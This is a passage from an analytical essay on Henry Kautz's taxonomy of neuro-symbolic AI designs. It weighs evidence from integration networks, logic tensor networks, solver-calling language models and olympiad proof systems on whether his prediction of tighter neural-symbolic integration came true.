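In this design, the symbolic program produces examples to train the network. Kautz said that training "compiles away" the rules, so a rule that turns A into B becomes a training pair (A, B). His example was *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, a paper from LeCun's company in which Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to find integrals. Mathematical software uses long and complicated algorithms for this task.

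Integration is hard but its reverse, differentiation, is easy, so the researchers started from the answers. A program writes down a random function, such as x tan²x, and differentiates it by the usual rules to get tan x (tan x + 2x/cos²x). The derivative becomes the problem, and the original function is its answer. The researchers made 40 million pairs this way and 40 million more by two other methods. The network then learned to translate problems into answers, as it might translate French into English.

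The network's first answer was right on 98.4% of 500 test problems. Mathematica, a leading commercial program, solved 84.0% when given 30 seconds for each problem.

Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on *Rebooting AI*, replied within weeks in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019). He called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". All 500 problems came from the differentiation method, which tends to produce long problems with short answers. A network trained only on such problems got 18.9% right on its first try when tested on problems from a different method. Lample and Charton had reported this weakness themselves, and found that training on a mixture of problems largely removed it. This fix requires someone to anticipate the kinds of problem that will come up.

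Davis's other objections are harder to fix with more data. Most complicated functions have no integral that can be written in terms of ordinary functions. Mathematica returns no answer for them, but the network always produces one, which in these cases must be wrong. A symbolic program can catch the mistake by differentiating the answer, and Lample and Charton used one to score their results. But a system that needs this check depends on the software it supposedly beats. Davis compared the network to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has learned no rules but has seen 80 million examples.

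Kautz made the related point that the design gives "no guarantee of correctness". The example on his slide happens to illustrate Davis's complaint. It shows the rule for integrating xⁿ, but the only letter in the network's integration problems was x, and the only whole numbers used to build them were −5 to 5. The network could learn to integrate x³ or x⁴, but nobody could have given it xⁿ to integrate.

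Later work mostly supports Davis. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports an analysis that found up to 74% of the test expressions differed from training examples only by a constant or a sign. Mathematica's score also depends heavily on who sets the test. It scored 98.30% in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), just behind a combination of eight networks, which scored 99.79%.

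Shafiq and colleagues also found that most researchers in the field now use networks to guide exact algorithms rather than replace them. In one system from 2024, a network selects the next integration rule to try, and ordinary software applies the rule if it fits and rejects it otherwise. A bad choice therefore wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. AlphaGo uses the same design, Symbolic[Neuro], and for tasks with exact answers it seems clearly better than replacing the algorithm with a network.

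### Neuro_{Symbolic}

The subscript means that the symbolic rules shape the network from within. Kautz's two examples were logic tensor networks and tensor product representations, which encode structures such as sentences as combinations of vectors. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) tested the method on 14 imaginary people whose friendships, smoking habits and cancers were partly known. Given these facts and some general rules, the network assigns a degree of truth to every statement, including those the facts leave open.

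In logic, the rule that smoking causes cancer can be written as "for every person x, if x smokes then x has cancer". An ordinary logical rule is either true or false, so a network cannot get gradually closer to satisfying it. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez therefore let truth take any value from 0 to 1. If S stands for "x smokes" and C for "x has cancer", then "if S then C" means the same as "not S, or C". They compute "not S" as 1 − S, and one of their options for "or" is to add the two values and cap the sum at 1.

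Suppose the network gives "Anna smokes" a truth of 0.9 and "Anna has cancer" a truth of 0.3. The rule's truth for Anna is (1 − 0.9) + 0.3 = 0.4. It ought to be 1, so the error is 0.6. Raising "Anna has cancer" to 0.4 would reduce the error to 0.5, and so would lowering "Anna smokes" to 0.8. Training adds up these errors over all the people, rules and known facts, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a "fully differentiable" logical language, meaning that a program can always calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the truth of a formula.

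This approach tolerates contradictions. One of the 14 people smokes and doesn't have cancer, which breaks the rule. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, but the network simply minimizes the total error.

The drawback is that a rule becomes a preference that the network can trade off against others. Kautz asked whether such a network could do "true combinatorial reasoning by cases", and a small example shows why he doubted it. If A or B is true, A implies C, and B implies C, then C must be true. But if A, B and C each have a truth value of 0.5, the same formulas give all three premises a value of exactly 1. The network can therefore satisfy the premises fully without concluding that C is true. Other formulas for "or" behave differently, and Badreddine and colleagues added a separate procedure for checking whether a statement follows from others, but training a network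 to respect rules clearly doesn't by itself make it draw their consequences.

### Neuro[Symbolic]

Kautz labelled the last design "My Favorite". In it, a neural network calls a true symbolic reasoner when a problem needs one. AlphaGo does the reverse, with a symbolic search that calls a neural network.

He illustrated it with a mouse in a maze. The mouse's neural network handles seeing, moving and remembering, and usually needs nothing else. When the mouse smells cheese, it recognizes a different kind of problem, finding a route. It writes the problem down in symbols, with the junctions and corridors as a map and Go_To(Cheese) as the goal. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the route. It can mark every junction one corridor away from the mouse, then every junction two corridors away, and so on until it reaches the cheese, and then trace the route back. The result is a list of instructions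 beginning Forward(1), Turn left, Forward(3). The network reads the list and moves the mouse's legs.

The mouse does not need to have seen this maze before. A network that had only learned from experience would guess at each turn based on how similar turns had worked out, whereas the algorithm gives the right answer in any maze if the map is right. Any mistake the network makes in drawing the map carries over into the answer.

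The maze makes the design easy to understand but shows little of its value, since finding a shortest path is quick even in a large maze. If the maze held 15 pieces of cheese and the mouse wanted the shortest tour of them all, there would be about 1.3 trillion orders to consider. Kautz wanted the design for problems like this, which need efficient combinatorial search. He hoped for reasoning that was both "super-human and super-neuro", beyond what people or neural networks could manage alone.

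Kautz took the division of labour from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman distinguished System 1, the fast, automatic thinking we use to recognize an angry face, from System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking we use to work out 17 × 24. Kautz assigned System 1 to the neural network and System 2 to the symbolic reasoner. He thought deliberate reasoning was rare in ordinary animal life but common in the work businesses want from AI, such as planning and scheduling.

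The system also needs a way to determine when to start the reasoner. Kautz based his answer on the work of the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called the attention schema, just as it keeps a model of where its limbs are. In Graziano's theory, this model helps the brain control its attention and also leads people to believe they are conscious. Kautz proposed using such a schema as the interface between the neural network and the symbolic reasoner. When the network's attention to a concept becomes very high, the system decodes the concept from a vector into a symbol and puts it in the schema. The reasoner starts when a goal also appears there.

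Graziano's theory requires neither symbols nor a solver, so it supports this proposal less than it might appear to. Kautz's idea needs only a place for the network to write down a problem and a signal to start solving it. A language model that calls a calculator has both without any model of its own attention. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes Kautz's later research as giving language models formal reasoning tools.

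### Why not keep the vectors?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also wanted deep learning to acquire System 2, but without a separate symbolic reasoner. He gave a talk on the subject in December 2019 and debated Marcus in Montreal later that month, seven weeks before Kautz's lecture. In "Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" (2019), Bengio, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues divided a network into modules that compete for attention, so that only a few are active at a time and they exchange little information. On this view, deliberate thought involves a few concepts at once, which are still represented as vectors.

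Kautz asked why the attention schema should not hold vectors, perhaps reduced ones. He answered that the best constraint-solving algorithms need symbols, and cited a 2016 result by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek as an example. They settled whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It is possible up to 7,824 but no further. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and a satisfiability solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores, producing a 200-terabyte proof. A network working with approximate vectors could not have been trusted with a proof that long, since one wrong step would ruin it.

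Kautz helped to invent modern satisfiability solving, so it is not surprising that his favourite design can use it. The example is still a good one, but it can't show how often people need AI to solve problems like that.

He anticipated three further objections, one being that the solver is not differentiable, so backpropagation can't pass through its all-or-nothing choices. Kautz replied that nobody would want to trace an error back through "a trillion inference steps anyway", and that the network could learn from the solver's inputs and outputs. The Concept Learner gives him some support, because it learned to write programs by trial and error. But Mao and colleagues found it essential to order its lessons carefully, from single objects to complex questions. Trial and error is slow when almost every first attempt fails and a failure doesn't show what to change.

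Another objection is that the solver handles only logic. Kautz largely conceded this. He thought the design could extend to probabilities but probably not to reasoning by similarity, which he had earlier in the talk called vital for most real-world domains. He answered that he wanted expert reasoning, not common sense, and that the network could still use similarity for everything else. But many expert problems require both logic and similarity. For example, a doctor who weighs drug interactions by strict rules must first decide which earlier patients this one resembles.

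The last objection is that brains contain nothing like a satisfiability solver. This didn't bother Kautz, who described the design as "a step toward superintelligence, not human intelligence". His position is consistent with his view that deep learning succeeds without resembling a brain, but it seems odd given that he borrowed the design's main parts from a psychologist and a neuroscientist. It is also slightly at odds with his view that superintelligence was far off.

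### How much did Kautz predict?

The strength of the prediction varies between versions. The abstract of the 2020 lecture doesn't mention combining networks and symbols. The 2021 slides end with the unqualified line "The next steps in AI are tighter symbolic-neuro integration". In the 2022 article, Kautz wrote more cautiously that many AI scientists believe the next advance will come from such a combination, and that nobody yet knows what form it will take.

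None of these versions gives a date. The broad claim would be hard to refute, because the list already counts ordinary language models as one kind of combination, and AlphaGo, also on the list, was almost four years old when Kautz spoke. The claim behind Neuro[Symbolic] is riskier, because it says that a network controlling an exact solver would do things that neither could do alone. Kautz presented that design as a favourite but never said it would win out over the others.

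## How researchers used the lecture, and whether its prediction came true

The first survey to use Kautz's list of designs appeared online within weeks of the lecture, and new papers still introduce the field with it in 2026. Researchers have never quite agreed on what the list contains or what belongs in each class. Their disagreement matters for judging his prediction, because whether AI has combined networks with symbols depends on what counts as combining them.

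### Five designs or six?

*Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) lists six designs, numbered Type 1 to Type 6. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Sarker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five, based on the video of the talk. It omits Neuro_{Symbolic}, the class for logic tensor networks, which d'Avila Garcez had helped to invent.

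Sarker's group then tried the categories on real research. They collected 43 neuro-symbolic papers that five leading AI conferences had published from 2011 to 2020, all but three of them since 2017, and sorted them:

| Design | Papers |
|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | 13 |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | 9 |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | 10 |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | 13 |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | 0 |

The column adds up to 45 because two papers fitted two categories. The field was tiny. Of the 1,900 papers that one of the five conferences accepted in 2020, only four were neuro-symbolic. The zero for Kautz's favourite design didn't surprise Sarker and colleagues, since he had presented it as a goal for future research. The zero still shows that he wasn't just describing what his colleagues were already doing.

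Later authors have added claims that Kautz's article does not contain. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, write that the six designs run in "ascending order of maturity", and that Kautz said no existing system had reached the last one. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, write that the designs run roughly in order of how closely their parts are integrated. The claim about the last design may come from d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), who wrote in *Neurosymbolic AI* that a full Type 6 system for combinatorial reasoning did not exist yet.

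The ranking by maturity is wrong if "mature" has its usual meaning. The first design includes the language models that more than a billion people now use, and the second includes AlphaGo. The fifth includes logic tensor networks, which were first demonstrated on an example with 14 fictional people.

### Complaints about the categories

The most common complaint is about the first design. Lamb and colleagues kept it, but noted that some would call it "a stretch" to describe standard deep learning as neuro-symbolic just because its inputs and outputs are words. A serious test of Kautz's prediction has to leave this design out.

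The categories also overlap. Sarker and colleagues found the descriptions "somewhat ambiguous" and the sorting far from straightforward. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb widened Kautz's fourth design, which offers no guarantee of correctness, to include systems that translate rules directly into a network's initial structure and weights. Some of these systems do guarantee correctness.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb themselves preferred to ask how a system represents concepts. In a localist representation, each concept has its own identifier, such as a single unit for "dog". In a distributed representation, "dog" is a pattern across many numbers that are also used to represent other concepts. They thought this distinction framed the debate more clearly than neurons against symbols, because distributed representations are better for learning and localist ones make exact reasoning easier.

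Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024) went further in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, sorting systems along seven dimensions drawn from statistical relational AI, an older field that combines logic with probability. One dimension is whether a system searches for a proof or for a setting of the variables that satisfies all the rules. Another is whether it treats a value of 0.7 as a degree of truth or as a probability. A third is how much of ordinary logic, probability and neural networks a system keeps when it combines them. Marra and colleagues found that systems that preserve logic and probability in full are usually slower, while those that handle large problems often relax the logic.

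This is more informative for someone choosing a method, since Kautz's notation doesn't indicate whether a system's conclusions can be trusted. But Marra and colleagues deliberately limited their survey to systems based on logic, so it has no obvious place for a language model that calls a calculator, while Kautz's list has a category for one. This may be why *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning in language models, still refers readers to his lecture for finer categories than its own three.

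### "Tools Are All You Need"

Kautz judged the prediction himself in "Tools Are All You Need", a draft from August 2024. Nerode and Liu (2024) printed it in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* with the other papers from a workshop in Dallas. The University of Virginia's *Talks* page lists his talk at the workshop as "Neuro-Symbolic AI, or, Are We Already There?" His answer was roughly yes, as he argued that giving a language model theorem provers and planners is enough for "a base-level integration" of System 1 and System 2.

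He demonstrated this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a satisfiability solver. He instructed GPT-4 to write SOLVE, followed by a logical formula in brackets, whenever it needed help. A small program detected that word, ran the solver and pasted the result into the conversation. Because GPT-4's own output triggered the solver, Kautz no longer needed the attention schema, which in the lecture was to determine when the reasoner should start.

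In his first puzzle, Alice, Bob and Charles own three houses in a row, and each house has a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog is not next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Without the solver, GPT-4 found a correct arrangement and then rejected it for one that put the dog beside the cat. With the solver, it turned the puzzle into a formula with 18 yes-or-no variables and reported a correct arrangement, with Alice and the cat on the left, Charles and the bird in the middle, and Bob and the dog on the right.

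Kautz wrote that GPT-4 had translated the puzzle perfectly. However, the formula allows Charles to live anywhere to the right of Alice, so it has a second solution in which Bob and Charles swap places. An exact solver guarantees that its answer satisfies the formula, but this one was asked for only one solution, and GPT-4 presented that solution as the only one. GPT-4 could have checked by adding a clause that ruled out the first answer and running the solver again.

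The other two examples needed more help. In one, a published puzzle about four ambassadors, GPT-4 left out the unstated rule that no two of them share a tie colour or a country. Kautz fixed this by explaining how such puzzles work. In the last example, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne's marital status is unknown. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

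The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. GPT-4 first added the conclusion to its formula as one more fact, which tests only whether the conclusion could be true. Kautz told it to add the opposite of the conclusion instead. The solver then found that no setting of the variables satisfied the formula, which proves the conclusion must be true.

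Kautz's three problems are only enough for a demonstration, and he called it a small case study. He reported no success rate, and he wrote the extra instructions after seeing what went wrong, much as a knowledge engineer did for an expert system. He proposed to continue this way, systematically developing prompts for many kinds of reasoning problem. XCON's owners found a similar collection of rules expensive to maintain.

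The puzzles are also too small to need a good solver. The first has only 36 possible arrangements of owners and pets, and the ambassadors puzzle has 331,776, which a laptop can check one by one in a moment. The puzzles test whether a language model can translate a problem into logic, but they don't involve the enormous searches for which Kautz wanted the design.

"Logic-LM" (2023) had already provided better evidence for the translation step. Liangming Pan and colleagues used language models to translate five sets of logic problems for symbolic solvers. On average, this improved accuracy by 39.2% over asking the model directly and by 18.4% over asking it to reason step by step.

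Kautz's larger claim, which he offered as a bold working hypothesis, was that a language model with reasoning tools is "sufficient to create true artificial intelligence" and may even be conscious, since it can reflect on its own reasoning. He expected sceptics to reply that the model is only pretending. His argument for tools doesn't depend on this hypothesis. He wrote that a network could in principle learn to carry out the steps of a theorem prover, but that building a prover that way would be "computationally perverse" when good ones already exist.

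### Is scaling enough?

Belle and Marcus (2026) made a stronger claim in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, presented at AAAI's conference six years after Kautz's lecture. They argued that training ever larger networks on more data will not produce reliable reasoning, and that symbolic components are probably necessary for further progress, though not sufficient.

Belle and Marcus's best argument is that nothing guarantees that a neural network will follow a rule. It assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may choose one that breaks the rule, even after training that penalized doing so. Valid logic also doesn't depend on names. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, whoever they are. Belle and Marcus think language models may do well on familiar problems but make mistakes when the details change. They conclude that a separate solver is "unavoidable".

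They cite "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), a test by Apple researchers in which models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones of the same kind. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving *n* discs from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023, and one wrong move ruins the solution. Language models can write a program of a few lines that prints all 1,023 moves correctly.

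Belle and Marcus treat code interpreters, which run programs that a model writes, as one neuro-symbolic approach. In a footnote, they say it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a satisfiability solver, but they don't resolve the question, even though their whole case depends on it. A satisfiability solver has its own search method, which the model need not understand. A Python interpreter only carries out instructions, so the model has to supply the method. Almost every leading AI product is neuro-symbolic if both count, but few are if only the solver does.

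The opposite view is that networks can learn to reason by themselves. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued more generally in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten those that build in human knowledge. The best example since then is the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one in 2025 by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. During training, its score on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without help from a solver.

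Even there, a simple program checked the answers during training. Sutton's argument also supports opponents of symbolic AI less than they sometimes suppose, because he named search, along with learning, as a method that benefits from more computing.

"Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini" (April 2025) gives a rough measure of how much a tool adds. OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 edition of the same exam by itself and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. The interpreter removed most of the errors, but the network already answered most problems correctly without it. The exam may overstate how much the tool helps, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can sometimes find it by trying them all.

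### Is calling a program integration?

Other researchers accept that tools help but deny that this fulfils the prediction. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb interpreted Kautz's last design as a "fully-integrated" system that does symbolic reasoning inside the network. Hamilton and Ali call a system neuro-symbolic only if its parts are closely coupled, and hybrid if they act independently. They found few or no examples of Neuro[Symbolic], although later in the same review they describe maintenance agents that call tools.

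This view has merit. When GPT-4 called Kautz's solver, the two exchanged a few lines of text. The solver could not detect that the formula misrepresented the puzzle, and GPT-4 learned nothing lasting from the result.

But Kautz used brackets to mean a subroutine, and a tool is a subroutine. Networks and tools have also become more closely coupled since 2024. Kautz had to explain his solver in a prompt, but according to TechTalks' *The evolution of LLM tool-use from API calls to agentic applications* (2025), newer models learn to use tools during training. When developers reward a model for tasks it completes with tools, the results of its tool calls help shape its weights, much as Kautz had expected a network to learn from its solver. I would count tool use as a weak form of Neuro[Symbolic].

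### Who found the proof?

Mathematics is the best place to test this because it needs exact reasoning, and the roles of the neural network and the symbolic program are fairly easy to separate. The program can find an answer itself, help the network search for one, or only check the network's answer.

"Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations" (2024), by Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University, describes AlphaGeometry, which finds proofs mainly with a symbolic engine. The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and deduces everything it can. If it can't reach a proof, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For instance, when the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model suggests marking the midpoint of the third side. This gives the engine two smaller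 triangles with matching sides, which it can use to finish the proof.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its engine solved only 14 without the language model's suggestions, but the engine made every deduction. In Kautz's notation this is Symbolic[Neuro], like AlphaGo. It also belongs under Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro, because the engine generated the examples that trained the language model. Belle and Marcus have good reason to claim AlphaGeometry as a success for neuro-symbolic AI.

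Google DeepMind tested an improved version of AlphaGeometry and a second system, AlphaProof, on the problems from the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. A neural network proposes steps, and Lean rejects the invalid ones and shows what remains to be proved. Lean therefore helps find the proofs as well as check them. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

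A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limit, a gold-medal score. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, so nobody had to translate anything, and human experts marked the proofs. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. No symbolic program found the answers, guided the search or checked the results.

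This is the hardest evidence for Belle and Marcus to explain, but they rely on the systems of 2024 and don't discuss it. They could reply that five out of six is no guarantee, or that symbolic programs may have produced or checked some of the training data, about which both companies disclosed little. Both replies are reasonable, but neither supports the claim that a model doing the reasoning must have a separate solver.

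Still, a network that can find a proof alone may need a program such as Lean to show that the proof is right. Few people can check a long and original proof, and a network that writes persuasively can make a false one look right. Belle and Marcus's argument is much stronger here, because they say a network can't guarantee correctness.

Kautz expected networks to recognize problems and symbolic programs to do the slow, deliberate reasoning. At the 2025 Olympiad, networks did the deliberate reasoning too. The design he favoured is now common, but the network more often calls a search engine, a Python interpreter or a proof checker than the kind of solver he spent his career improving. Such solvers are still the best tools for some tasks, such as repeating the 2016 proof about colouring whole numbers.
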